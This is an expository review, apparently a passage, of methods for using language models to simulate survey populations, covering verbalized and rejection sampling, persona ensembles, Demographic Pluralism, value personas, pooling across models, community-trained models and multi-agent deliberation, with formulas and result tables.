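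The method still depends on the model doing the arithmetic. Misaki and Akiba warn that models below about 8 billion parameters may fail, and that a model may use only the first character as a shortcut. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Sample What You Say* that the best method without training removed only 19 percent of the sampling error in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, so they trained the model to sample from the distribution it states.

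Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, take some of the randomness from outside. Their "verbalized rejection sampling" starts with software flipping a fair coin. The model sees the result and the target probabilities, and decides whether to accept or reject the flip. The software keeps the accepted flips. For a target $P$ and a proposal $Q$, the correct probability of accepting a result $x$ is

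$$A(x) = \frac{P(x)}{M\,Q(x)}, \qquad M = \max_x \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

For a 70–30 target and a fair coin, $M$ is 1.4. The model should accept every A and 43 percent of the Bs, which leaves 70 As for every 30 Bs.

Xiao and colleagues tested 101 target probabilities from 0 to 1, drawing 100 samples for each. For Llama 3.1 70B, the total error fell from 19.8 to 6.1, or from 0.20 to 0.06 per target. Even a perfect sampler would have an error of about 0.03 per target with only 100 samples. Errors also fell for the three other models, usually by more than half.

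The model often got the formula wrong by leaving out $M$. If it accepted flips at the resulting rates, it would keep 60 percent of the Bs and produce a split of 62.5 to 37.5, which is wrong but far from collapsed. Surprisingly, explaining the correct formula raised the total error slightly, to 7.4. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the coin flip with a fixed result, the error was 11.9, so both the prompt's wording and the outside coin helped.

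### Drawing with an outside random number generator

Both methods were tested with the target already in the prompt. In a survey simulation, the model has to estimate the target first. Once it has written down the percentages, software can sample from them. If the model states 55, 20, 15 and 10 percent for A to D, the software assigns A the range from 0 to 0.55, B from 0.55 to 0.75, C from 0.75 to 0.90 and D the rest. A random number of 0.62 then selects B. Over many draws, the share of each answer converges to the stated percentage.

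A poll estimate doesn't require drawing answers from the stated distribution, because the stated percentages are already the estimate. Drawing 100 answers from them would add a typical error of 0.06. Drawing is useful when a simulation needs individual answers. Each persona's answer could then come from a separate distribution stated for that persona, but the stated distributions in Jang and colleagues' study described the whole population, so their results don't show how accurate this would be.

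A conversation is harder because nobody can list all the possible replies in advance. The model has to write a few candidates at every turn, and any reply it leaves out can't be sampled. Each choice also changes which replies make sense next, so the model would have to state new probabilities at every turn. With five candidates per turn, a ten-turn conversation has nearly 10 million possible paths.

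Zhang and colleagues tried this on conversations in which one person asks another to donate to charity. The simulated donations came closer to the human distribution than with direct prompting, and GPT-4.1 matched a smaller model trained on real conversations. But the replies remained harder to read than people's. Misaki and Akiba point out that a random number can select from a list, but in creative writing the model still has to turn it into a story. On a test of open-ended requests, DeepSeek-R1 gave 6.2 distinct responses out of eight with a seed string and 4.7 without one. The test doesn't measure whether people would give those responses as often as the model does.

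### How far can a stated distribution be trusted?

An error of 0.22 is still large. If the population splits 55, 20, 15 and 10 percent, a random sample of about eight people would have the same error on average. Asking a model is far cheaper than drawing such a sample and can cover many questions at once, but a small survey would easily be more accurate.

Better sampling cannot reduce error in the model's stated percentages, because even perfect draws from wrong percentages reproduce the error. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may be worse for populations that the training data cover poorly, and that nobody can verify it for a new population without human answers. Getting the same percentages on every call would show only that the model is consistent. A researcher could test the model on questions the population has already answered, but good results may not carry over to a new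 topic.

The model may also be repeating published polls. The Pew results in OpinionQA were public before OpenAI released GPT-4o, and a request for percentages resembles a published results table more than a request to play one respondent does. Some of the gap between 0.46 and 0.22 could therefore reflect memory of the results, which would not help with questions that no pollster has asked.

Meister and colleagues' data offer a partial check. They asked 346 people how likely they were to read various books, so no model could have seen the answers in a published poll. Models matched these preferences less well than political and cultural opinions. Memorized polls could explain this gap, but so could a lack of text about who likes which books. Distinguishing these explanations would require surveys on familiar political topics conducted after the model's training cutoff.

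## Do persona prompts reproduce the variety of a population?

Researchers can ask a model to play many different people and pool their answers, instead of asking it for a population's percentages. The approach goes back to *Out of One, Many* (Argyle and colleagues, 2023). According to *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026), Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 detailed descriptions of Americans' backgrounds. For some surveys and some groups, the resulting "silicon samples" came close to real people's answers.

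In Jang and colleagues' tests, pooled answers from personas did much worse than stated percentages. But each persona usually gave the same answer every time, whereas real people who fit the same description often disagree.

### Differences between groups and within them

If each group $g$ makes up a share $w_g$ of the population, the share of people who give answer $a$ is a weighted average, or mixture, of the groups' shares:

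$$P(a) = \sum_g w_g\, P(a \mid g)$$

This is exact for real people. A persona ensemble replaces $P(a \mid g)$, the distribution of answers within group $g$, with the model's answers when it is prompted to answer as a member of that group.

On a yes-or-no question, let $p_g$ be the share of group $g$ that says yes and $p$ the share of the whole population. The variance of the answers then splits into two parts:

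$$p(1-p) = \underbrace{\sum_g w_g (p_g - p)^2}_{\text{between groups}} + \underbrace{\sum_g w_g\, p_g(1-p_g)}_{\text{within groups}}$$

Suppose 30, 40, 45 and 65 percent of people in four equal-sized groups say yes, or 45 percent overall. The total variance is 0.248, with 0.016 between groups and 0.231 within them. About 93 percent of the variance is therefore among people with the same description.

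Suppose the model always gives each group's most common answer. Three groups say no and one says yes, so the simulated share of yes answers is 25 percent instead of 45. The variance within groups drops to zero, and the variance between them rises from 0.016 to 0.188. The simulated population has too little disagreement overall and far too much between groups. Adding more personas from the same four groups does not change this.

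On a five-point scale, the variety can disappear. If four groups average 2.8, 3.0, 3.2 and 3.4, and each persona gives its group's average rounded to a whole number, every persona answers 3.

Real populations probably look much like the four-group example. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht et al., 2026) cites Hu and Collier's finding that persona variables usually explain less than 10 percent of the variation in how people label texts. A persona ensemble therefore needs a way to make simulated people with the same description disagree.

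### Several perspectives per group

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, do this by giving each group several opinions. Their method needs no survey answers:

1. A language model picks the attributes that matter for the question and country. Age and gender always count, and the model can add education, religion or ethnicity.
2. Software lists every combination of these attributes and weights each one by multiplying published national shares.
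3. The software removes combinations with zero weight, the model removes those it finds implausible, and the software rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1. About 32 groups remain on average.
4. For each group, the model invents one typical person and writes one to three short opinions that such a person might hold.
5. The model under test answers the survey question once for each opinion, and the software records its probabilities for the answer options.
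6. The software averages these distributions within each group and then across groups.

With $m_g$ opinions in group $g$, the result is

$$P(a) = \sum_g w_g \left(\frac{1}{m_g} \sum_{j=1}^{m_g} P_{gj}(a)\right)$$

Averaging within groups first stops a group from gaining influence just because the model wrote more opinions for it.

A question from Pakistan shows why the extra opinions matter. It is about whether protecting the environment should take priority even if that means less growth and fewer jobs. The model wrote 11 opinions for four groups (younger and older Muslim men and women). Of the three opinions for older men, one treats the environment as a gift from Allah and another stresses jobs. The probability of agreeing ranges from 13 to 91 percent across these three opinions, but only from 43 to 75 percent across the four group averages.

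Averaging all 11 opinions gives 60 percent agreement, the same as the survey. Direct prompting, which names only the country, gives 78 percent. Keeping only the first opinion in each group would have given almost 90 percent. Wu and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the method, and the accuracy here is far from typical.

They tested the method on 28,763 pairs of country and question from GlobalOpinionQA. One baseline, Modular Pluralism, averages answers informed by several specially trained models. The table shows the average Jensen-Shannon distance from the survey answers, with all groups weighted equally.

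| Method | Mistral-7B | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 0.322 | 0.418 | 0.391 | 0.408 |
| Modular Pluralism | 0.329 | 0.337 | 0.355 | 0.337 |
| Demographic Pluralism | 0.287 | 0.267 | 0.268 | 0.276 |
| One opinion per group | 0.306 | 0.340 | 0.385 | 0.396 |
| Several opinions, no groups | 0.302 | 0.311 | 0.306 | 0.315 |

The distance was 8.4 to 26.4 percent lower than for Modular Pluralism, including results on VITAL, a subset of health and environment questions. On GlobalOpinionQA, reducing each group to one opinion worsened results more than any other change Wu and colleagues tried. For the two Qwen models, it removed nearly all the gain over direct prompting. On all four models, using several opinions without demographic groups worked better than using demographic groups with one opinion each. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come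 from variety within groups.

On VITAL, by contrast, using all the attributes for every question did the most harm, and Mistral-7B did best with one opinion per group (0.275 against 0.328).

Wu and colleagues don't report a score for the uniform answer, so the gains could partly reflect flatter distributions. Two of their results suggest that flattening isn't the whole explanation. With Mistral-7B, the probability on the two most popular answers rose from 55 to 58 percent on questions where no answer had more than 60 percent support, and flattening would normally lower it. They also used the original survey records to find how 79 percent of the simulated groups had actually answered. For Qwen2.5-7B, having several opinions reduced the distance from these groups' actual answers from 0.381 to 0.267, so errors that cancel between groups can't explain the improvement.

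More varied opinions did not always help. When Wu and colleagues had a larger model, Qwen3-32B, write the personas and opinions, the opinions differed more from one another, but the distance for Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.268 to 0.279 on GlobalOpinionQA and from 0.255 to 0.310 on VITAL. In one example about air pollution in Argentina, none of the larger model's three opinions called it a very big problem, so averaging could not restore that view.

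The method is also slow. It took about 62,000 seconds on one graphics processor to cover GlobalOpinionQA with Mistral-7B, compared with 854 seconds for direct prompting. Keeping only the 20 to 30 opinions with the largest weights gave nearly the same accuracy, so a faster version looks feasible.

### Compared with training on survey answers

Wu and colleagues also compared their method with fine-tuning on survey data. They used a method by Cao and colleagues to train each model on the answer shares for 730 questions, then tested it on 1,191 others. The table again gives Jensen-Shannon distances.

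| Method | Mistral-7B | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 0.327 | 0.417 | 0.394 | 0.406 |
| Modular Pluralism | 0.305 | 0.316 | 0.308 | 0.315 |
| Fine-tuning on survey answers | 0.217 | 0.362 | 0.539 | 0.314 |
| Demographic Pluralism | 0.292 | 0.272 | 0.270 | 0.281 |

Demographic Pluralism beat fine-tuning on three of the four models, which is impressive for a method that uses no survey answers. But Qwen2.5-7B was less accurate after fine-tuning than with direct prompting, so that run probably failed, and a better training setup might have changed the result. On Mistral-7B, fine-tuning won by a wide margin, and its 0.217 is the best score in the table. The comparison shows that this fine-tuning method is unreliable across models, but it is weak evidence of how well training can work when it succeeds.

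The lead over Modular Pluralism is also smaller here, at 4 to 14 percent. Modular Pluralism scored better on these questions than on the full set, while the other methods barely changed. A random selection of questions shouldn't favour one method like this, and Wu and colleagues don't explain the difference.

They also tested Prompts to Proxies, which leaves the model unchanged and uses survey answers to learn how much weight to give each simulated respondent in a fixed set. In the 19 countries where a comparison was possible, its distances ranged from 0.290 to 0.360, compared with 0.265 to 0.291 for Demographic Pluralism.

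### Why did equal weights work better?

The mixture formula weights each group in proportion to its size. Yet on GlobalOpinionQA, equal weights beat population weights for all four models, by 0.002 to 0.008. If the population weights and the model's answers for each group were both correct, population weights would give exactly the right result, so the advantage of equal weights must come from errors in at least one of them.

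Suppose one group makes up 80 percent of a population and 40 percent of its members say yes, while another makes up the remaining 20 percent and 70 percent of its members say yes. The true total is 46 percent. If the model wrongly estimates 20 percent for the larger group but is right about the smaller one, weighting the groups by population gives 30 percent and weighting them equally gives 45 percent. Equal weights come closer only because they reduce the influence of the worse estimate. If the model had been right about both groups, population weights would have given 46 percent and equal weights 55 percent.

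Wu and colleagues suggest that the models were less accurate for larger groups, but their evidence is weak. For Qwen2.5-7B on GlobalOpinionQA, the correlation between a group's weight and its error ranged from −0.006 in the richest set of countries to 0.059 in the poorest. They also measured each group's error as its distance from the whole country's answers, so a group that really differs from the rest of the country would count as inaccurate.

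There are other possible explanations. If the errors are mostly random, equal weights will cancel more of them than weights concentrated on a few large groups. The population weights are also only approximate, because multiplying national shares assumes that attributes are unrelated. If 40 percent of people have a degree and 60 percent are Christian, Christians with degrees get a weight of 24 percent, even if graduates are much less religious than average.

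Equal weighting is still not a fair way to represent a population. In a country split 90–10 between two groups, it would give the smaller group half the influence. Wu and colleagues also warn against treating it as a general rule.

### When do personas help?

Other studies have found smaller gains, or none. Taday Morocho and colleagues described 2,596 American respondents to the World Values Survey by up to eight attributes, including age, income and religion. They asked two models to answer 31 questions for each person, with and without the description. Llama-2-13B chose the person's real answer 36.6 percent of the time with the description and 37.0 percent without it. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 39.8 and 39.1 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant. Random guessing would have scored 27.3 percent.

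This is good evidence that demographic descriptions did little to help these models predict individuals. It is much weaker evidence about populations, because a simulation can produce the right share of each answer and still match few individuals. In the four-group example, a simulation that reproduced every group's shares exactly would match a respondent's answer 54 percent of the time, while answering no for everyone would match 55 percent of the time.

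The averages also hide changes within groups. With personas, the share of Llama's answers that matched those of people who had never had a job fell from 39 to 31 percent. Taday Morocho and colleagues found that the largest changes tended to occur in small groups, where chance has the most effect. A researcher studying a minority would still have reason to worry.

Fröhling and colleagues compared whole distributions of answers and asked whether personas help more on questions that divide people. They chose the ten questions with the most varied answers and the ten with the least varied from each of four surveys in the United States and Germany. Six models with 3 to 70 billion parameters answered in the role of the real respondents, with each respondent described by five attributes. For comparison, the models also answered the same number of times without a persona.

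Personas brought the answers closer to the survey results on average, and worked better on the divided questions than on the united ones. Without personas the pattern was reversed. This makes sense, because a model that always gives the majority answer is nearly right when almost everyone agrees, and a persona can then only pull it away. On a divided question, the model needs some reason to give different answers. (The earlier studies of text labelling that Fröhling and colleagues cite found the opposite, with personas working better where people agreed.)

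The difference is much smaller in Wu and colleagues' results. For Mistral-7B, Demographic Pluralism reduced the distance from 0.30 to 0.26 on questions where no answer had more than 60 percent support, and from 0.35 to 0.32 on the others.

Some of the spread that personas add may come simply from varying the prompt, since Jang and colleagues showed that even rewording a question adds some spread. Fröhling and colleagues didn't test personas with shuffled attributes, which would have separated this effect from that of the persona information. But the choice of attributes mattered, especially on divided questions, so the models must have used some of the information. Attributes that correlated with the target answer in the survey data worked better than those a language model picked as relevant.

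Finding the best attributes by correlation is a practical problem because it requires people's answers to the target question, or at least to a similar one.

### Persona collapse

In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether longer descriptions make simulated people more individual. They used 1,144 fictional people, each described by 26 attributes such as age, country, politics and hobbies. They had eight models answer a 44-question personality test as each person, then compared the results with the answers of 2,058 Americans.

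Xiao and colleagues measured "coverage" by drawing a neighbourhood around each real person's set of answers, based on the distance to similar people, and calculating the share of neighbourhoods that contained a simulated person. Coverage ranged from 0.06 to 0.80. Seven of the eight models also produced answers more tightly clustered than people's. The researchers call it persona collapse when personas with very different descriptions give similar answers. Raising the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 increased coverage only slowly.

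The fictional people came from many countries and included unusual combinations of attributes, so they were not a fair sample of Americans. But when Xiao and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the profiles of the 2,058 real participants, its answers still formed separate clusters, so the mix of personas can't be the only cause.

Stereotyping explains part of the problem. The descriptions set each personality trait to low, neutral or high, and the models that followed these labels most closely also exaggerated them. Xiao and colleagues divided the gap between the high and low groups by the typical spread within a group. The result was above 6 for every model that followed the labels closely, and 13.7 for Qwen3-32B. At 13.7, if the two groups were equal in size, about 98 percent of their combined variance would lie between them, much as it does for the single-answer personas in the four-group example.

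Xiao and colleagues compare these gaps with ordinary differences between human groups, where a gap of 2 would already be huge. That comparison is too harsh, because people chosen for being high or low on a trait would also differ a great deal. If a trait follows a bell curve, the top and bottom thirds of a population differ by about 4 on this measure. Most models still have gaps larger than 4, and several have gaps two or three times that size.

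On moral questions, a persona's political views had almost no effect, explaining at most 0.5 percent of the variance in its answers. Qwen3-32B's most conservative and most liberal personas both tended to choose the middle rating. There were no human answers for comparison, but politics probably matters more than this to people's moral judgments. A model can therefore exaggerate one attribute and ignore another, and no single correction for stereotyping will fix both.

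Training a model for role-play didn't solve the problem either. CoSER-Llama-8B, trained on fictional characters, had a coverage of 0.16, compared with 0.47 for the Llama model it came from. CoSER-Llama-8B gave the middle answer to 84 percent of the personality questions.

### Personas built from people's values

Demographic labels only indirectly indicate what someone thinks. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos et al., 2026) instead describes each persona by a real respondent's answers to other questions. These are the World Values Survey questions that researchers use to place countries on two scales, from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression. A language model turns each answer into a short statement of the person's values. Another model then answers new questions as that person, and the method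 averages its answer probabilities over many such people.

Abels and colleagues tested 12 models on 35 questions in ten countries. Value personas usually predicted a country's average answer better than naming the country or describing people by their demographics. The gains were largest for countries such as Ghana, which the models otherwise predicted poorly. Answers from value personas were also more varied than those from naming the country, but far less varied than the survey answers.

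Raising the temperature adds variety, but on an ordered scale it also moves the average towards the middle. Suppose a model assigns 2, 8, 85 and 5 percent to the four steps of a scale, for an average of 2.93. A temperature of 3 changes the shares to about 13, 21, 47 and 18 percent, and the average falls to 2.70. If the original average was accurate, raising the temperature has made it less accurate.

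Abels and colleagues correct for this by adding a second factor to the temperature formula:

$$q_k \propto p_k^{1/T}\, e^{\beta r_k}$$

Here $r_k$ is the position of answer $k$ on the scale, and software chooses $\beta$ to keep the average unchanged. In the example, the shares become about 8, 17, 49 and 26 percent, and the average returns to 2.93. The fourth answer now has a larger share than the second, which temperature alone could never achieve. However, the new order comes only from preserving the average and may be wrong.

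The correction adds no spread if each answer is less likely than the previous one by a constant factor, as with shares in the ratio 125 to 25 to 5 to 1. In that case, $e^{\beta r_k}$ exactly cancels the effect of the temperature.

Abels and colleagues chose the temperature for each question by fitting it to all the other questions. The variance of the corrected answers came much closer to the variance in the survey. This is a fair test because no question was used to fit its own temperature, but it compares only variance. The paper doesn't report the distance between the full distributions.

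Value personas also need more data than Demographic Pluralism, which uses only published population statistics. Abels and colleagues use individual people's answers from the target country, so their method can extend an existing survey to new questions but can't replace the survey.

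## Does sampling from several models or agents add real variety?

Personas vary the prompt but usually keep the same model, so all the simulated people share that model's errors. One alternative is to average independent answers from several developers' models. Another is to train small models on the writing of particular communities and show those models' comments to a larger model. Researchers have also given copies of a model different roles or profiles and had these agents discuss a question before answering it.

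### What averaging two models can do

Averaging two models' distributions, $P_1$ and $P_2$, gives a pool $M$ with entropy

$$H(M) = \tfrac{1}{2}H(P_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}H(P_2) + JS(P_1,P_2)$$

The last term is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the models. It is zero if their answer distributions are identical and 1 bit if they have no answers in common. Pooling therefore adds spread only to the extent that those distributions differ.

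Whether the added spread matches the population depends on the models' errors. The pool's error on each answer is the average of the models' errors, so errors cancel only when they are in opposite directions. The table pairs the collapsed model from the opening example (99 percent on A) with four possible second models and gives total variation distances from the same population, whose answers split 55, 20, 15 and 10 percent.

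| Second model | Its own distance | Pool's entropy (bits) | Pool's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% on A | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| 81, 10, 5, 4 | 0.26 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| 99% on B | 0.79 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| 99% on D | 0.89 | 1.06 | 0.40 |

When the second model splits 81, 10, 5 and 4, both models overstate A and understate everything else, so their errors don't cancel and the second model alone does better than the pool. Pooling with a model that favours B adds as much spread as pooling with one that favours D, but the result is closer to the population because more people chose B. Even then, the pool only equals the uniform answer's 0.30, since two collapsed models can cover only two of the four answers.

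### How alike are different developers' models?

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) sampled 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. It used embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers, to measure how similar the responses were. Responses to the same request from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired responses. The paper warns that an ensemble may add little diversity if its members had similar training.

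The random pairs are a weak comparison, because two responses to the same request share a topic even when their ideas differ. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed responses from 43 of the original study's models. Pairs that answered the same request with different ideas still had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Two models with an average similarity of 0.71 could therefore disagree a lot. Some excess similarity remained, since the original study's same-request pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs.

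Counting the ideas themselves gives clearer evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues asked each of 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI 50 times for a metaphor about time, and had a language model label what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the 750 responses. Much of the remaining variety came from five models that tended to list several metaphors in one response. Among responses that gave only one metaphor, 85.1 percent compared time to a river.

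There was no human comparison, and people may often choose a river too, since it is a very old metaphor for time. The same pool would look collapsed if half of people chose a river and accurate if four in five did. However, *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) reports that Wenger and Kenett found models' answers on standard creativity tests to be much more alike than people's.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on 279 open-ended requests, separating what responses say from how they say it. Measured by embeddings, two responses to the same request were on average 0.10 apart if they came from the same model and 0.18 apart if they came from different models, while random pairs were 0.90 apart. Models differed far more in how they opened a response, but that variety is not useful for a survey. The distances between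 openings were 0.07 for the same model, 0.32 for different models and 0.36 for random pairs.

Between 2024 and 2026, responses from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while responses from different models became less alike on 14 of 21. Compared with sampling the first model again, adding a second model may therefore add more variety than it used to. But many of these measures concern form, and different models became more alike on the embedding measure.

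A different prompt can also add variety. Schaeffer and colleagues measured effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which responses vary. When the prompt simply asked for a metaphor, effective rank was 17.4 within a single model and 43.7 for all 15 models together. When the prompt described a poet who avoids clichés, the figures rose to 28.9 and 120.2. The pooled figures are higher partly because they use 15 times as many responses. The poet prompt didn't significantly increase the number of distinct ideas, so some of the added variety is probably in wording.

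The two groups of researchers disagree about the remedy. Jiang and colleagues regard inference-time methods as part of the solution but want training to preserve diversity by default. When they tested min-p sampling, 81 percent of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.7. Schaeffer and colleagues reasonably reply that one sampling method's failure is weak evidence about other inference-time methods.

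Models from different developers can favour the same answer, and pooling their responses will not reduce that answer's share. None of these studies compares a pool with survey results, so they don't show how often models make the same errors on opinion questions. A researcher could measure this by checking how often the models differ from published survey results in the same direction.

### Models trained on particular communities

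Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Pluralism*, tried to create useful disagreement on purpose. To estimate a population's answers, their method works as follows:

1. The researchers fine-tune six copies of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, each on a different collection of text. The collections are left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news, and the same three for social media.
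2. Each of these "community models" writes a comment on the survey question.
3. The main model answers the question six times, with a different comment in the prompt each time, and the software records its answer probabilities.
4. The software averages the six distributions. The weights can reflect the population, for example each party's share of registered voters.

The main model's weights stay fixed, but the method isn't purely inference-time because the community models have to be trained. The main model, rather than the community models, produces all six distributions of survey answers, so its errors can persist in all of them.

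The table shows the average Jensen-Shannon distance from survey answers on GlobalOpinionQA.

| Main model | Alone | With community comments |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, base | 0.329 | 0.274 |
| Llama 2 13B, tuned | 0.322 | 0.286 |
| ChatGPT, base counterpart | 0.360 | 0.274 |
| ChatGPT, tuned | 0.435 | 0.316 |

With the comments, tuned ChatGPT matched the surveys more closely than its base counterpart did without them. Only telling it to reflect diverse values achieved much less, at 0.390. But the comments also improved the base model, which still matched the surveys better than the tuned one, so they didn't fully make up for the effects of tuning. Feng and colleagues don't report the uniform answer's score, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from flatter distributions. Demographic Pluralism later did better with opinions that an ordinary model wrote for each demographic group.

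The improvement depended on which communities the models represented. It averaged 25.8 percent for the United States but 9.3 percent for Nigeria, where the base version of Llama 2 got worse as its distance rose from 0.274 to 0.296. The six community models were trained mostly on text from Western news outlets and Reddit. Adding a seventh, trained on descriptions of African cultures, reduced the distance for Nigeria and Kenya by about 6.7 percent, which suggests it supplied something the others lacked.

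### Fitting the weights to a survey

In *Prompts to Proxies*, Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025) learn how much weight to give each simulated respondent, without changing the models. They first generate 300 agents that all run on the same model, each with a short profile built from attributes such as income, ideology or personality. The software creates more agents from the kinds of attribute that produce varied answers, and looks for new attributes on questions where the agents mostly agree. This stage uses no human answers.

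The agents then answer questions for which the survey results are known, and a lasso regression chooses their weights:

$$\min_w \sum_{i,k}\Big(r_{ik} - \sum_j w_j d_{jik}\Big)^2 + \alpha\sum_j |w_j|$$

Here $r_{ik}$ is the share of people who gave answer $k$ to question $i$, and $d_{jik}$ is 1 if agent $j$ gave that answer and 0 otherwise. The last term sets many weights to exactly zero. Another penalty keeps the predicted shares for each question close to a total of 1. In one run on a survey about trust in science, the regression kept 58 of the 300 agents.

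A more varied pool reduced error on held-out questions. Across 14 Pew surveys, its mean squared error was 0.014, or typically about 12 percentage points per answer, compared with 0.025 for agents that a model invented from the survey topic alone and 0.029 for personas based on census data. All three used the same regression.

The fitted weights helped even more. On the science survey, replacing them with equal weights raised the error from 0.0087 to 0.0332, doubling the typical miss from about 9 points to 18. Most of the match therefore depends on the survey data used to fit them, while the agents' variety gives the regression different answers to weight.

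The weights don't represent shares of the population, because many different combinations of agents can fit the same results. Wang and colleagues took agents generated for the United States, refitted their weights to Hong Kong's answers, and got a lower average error than with agents generated for Hong Kong. But on the questions where the two places differed most, the Hong Kong agents more often had the lower error.

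The method works for new questions in the same survey, but Wang and colleagues don't claim that it carries over to other surveys. They built agents from six models, but used only one model at a time. The same regression could weight answers from several companies' models, which would directly test whether the models' errors offset one another.

### What happens when agents talk first

Discussion can amplify a majority even when the agents' initial opinions match the population's. Suppose 80 percent of a population holds A and 20 percent holds B. Agents holding these views in the same proportions form random groups of five, and each group adopts its majority's answer. A group chooses B only if at least three of its members started with B, which happens 6 percent of the time, so B's share falls from 20 percent to 6 percent.

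This can help when a question has a correct answer, because the majority is often right and a correct minority may persuade the others. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) explains the benefit of discussion by how accurate a single agent is and how often agents withhold disagreement. An opinion poll question has no correct answer, so the same process only distorts the share each answer receives.

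Several experiments have found that agents conform, though their designs differ in how much they encourage it:

- In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), 80 percent of agents privately opposed a policy. Between 55 and 65 percent conformed in groups of 10 to 40, with no trend by group size. If 60 percent of the opponents conformed, opposition would appear to be 32 percent instead of 80. But the prompt told the opponents to share their thoughts "while fitting in", so the experiment partly produced the conformity it measured.
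- *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025) placed agents in networks where 20 percent started with the minority answer. A minority that said "no" survived in several network layouts, while a minority that said "yes" quickly disappeared in all of them. The model's own leaning towards one answer therefore mattered, as well as the number of agents on each side.
- Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, tested three model families on ethical questions and news. Positions moved towards consensus, and discussion erased up to 72 percent of the facts that mattered to the issue.

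Discussion among agents doesn't always change the overall split of opinion. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) simulated a South Korean deliberative poll, in which a panel of citizens studied and debated whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. The 498 agents were based on real participants' survey records and debated in 83 groups of six. Support for resuming was 57.0 percent at first and 59.3 percent after the agents read both sides' arguments. It was 59.2 percent after three rounds of debate, and the same when agents instead reasoned without hearing one another or only restated their positions. The debate didn't shrink the minority overall, but it also didn't increase support beyond the level reached after reading. The agents matched neither the real panel's starting opinions nor its later changes.

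Models can also overreact to information. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) compared 526 personas with participants in America in One Room, a US deliberative poll, on 72 questions. Gemini, Claude and Llama changed their answers by five to seven times as much as the participants did.

### Why independent answers should come first

An ordinary poll measures what people think before any organised discussion, so a simulation of one should collect each agent's answer before the agent sees anyone else's. If the agents confer first, the simulation estimates opinion after discussion, even if they behave like people. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) analysed three large deliberative polls and found that discussion increased the variance of participants' opinions on some questions and reduced it on others, so no standard correction can recover the share of people giving each answer before discussion from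 the shares afterwards.

Discussion also reduces the amount of evidence in a sample. If 100 agents talk in groups of five and every group reaches agreement, the result contains only 20 separate answers. More generally, if the correlation between any two agents' answers is $\rho$, then $n$ agents are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 100 agents and a correlation of 0.2, this is fewer than five. Separate calls avoid this loss, but they don't remove errors that all the agents share because they run on the same model.

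If the target is opinion after deliberation, the simulation should include discussion. The answers from before the discussion are still needed, because without them a researcher can't tell whether a wrong result came from the starting opinions or from the discussion.

### How many calls each design needs

The table gives approximate calls for one question, assuming that every answer, comment or turn in a discussion takes a separate call.

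| Design | Calls per question |
|---|---|
| Five models, one stated distribution each | 5 |
| Five models, 100 sampled answers each | 500 |
| Modular Pluralism | 12 (6 comments and 6 main-model answers) |
| Prompts to Proxies | 300 while fitting the weights, then 58 for a new question in the run described above |
| The South Korean debate simulation | About 3,000 (498 agents, three surveys and three rounds) |

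Persona studies that use several models can become much larger. *Tastes without distinction* (2026), a study of cultural tastes, used GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 to produce 554,940 synthetic responses. Counting calls understates the computation that discussion requires, because the prompt for each turn usually has to include the earlier ones. In *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), five agents speak in each of two rounds with the full transcript passed forward, so the model must process nine earlier turns to produce the tenth.

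## Do correct totals on each question make a realistic population?

Suppose half of a population supports a carbon tax and half supports stricter gun laws. Both invented populations below have these totals. The figures are percentages.

| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Supports both | 40 | 10 |
| Supports only the carbon tax | 10 | 40 |
| Supports only the gun laws | 10 | 40 |
| Supports neither | 40 | 10 |

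In Population 1, people who support one policy usually support the other, and the correlation between the two answers is 0.6. In Population 2, it is −0.6. A campaign looking for people who support both policies would find four times as many in Population 1. The total variation distance between the populations is zero on each question but 0.6 across the four combinations of answers.

Temperature, fitted regressions and stated distributions usually deal with one question at a time, so they can't distinguish between these populations. If software draws each simulated person's two answers separately from the correct totals, each combination of answers is expected 25 percent of the time. The correlation between the answers is then zero, which is wrong for both populations.

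Training on single questions has the same weakness. In *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, Huang, Li and Shao (2026) fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on Europeans' answers to a questionnaire about values, then tested it on other countries. They trained one version on each question separately and another on complete questionnaires as well. Both matched the human answers to single questions equally closely, with an average Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.014. But they differed on Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer related questions and is normally between 0 and 1. The first version's alpha differed from the human value by 0.49 on average, and the second's by 0.03.

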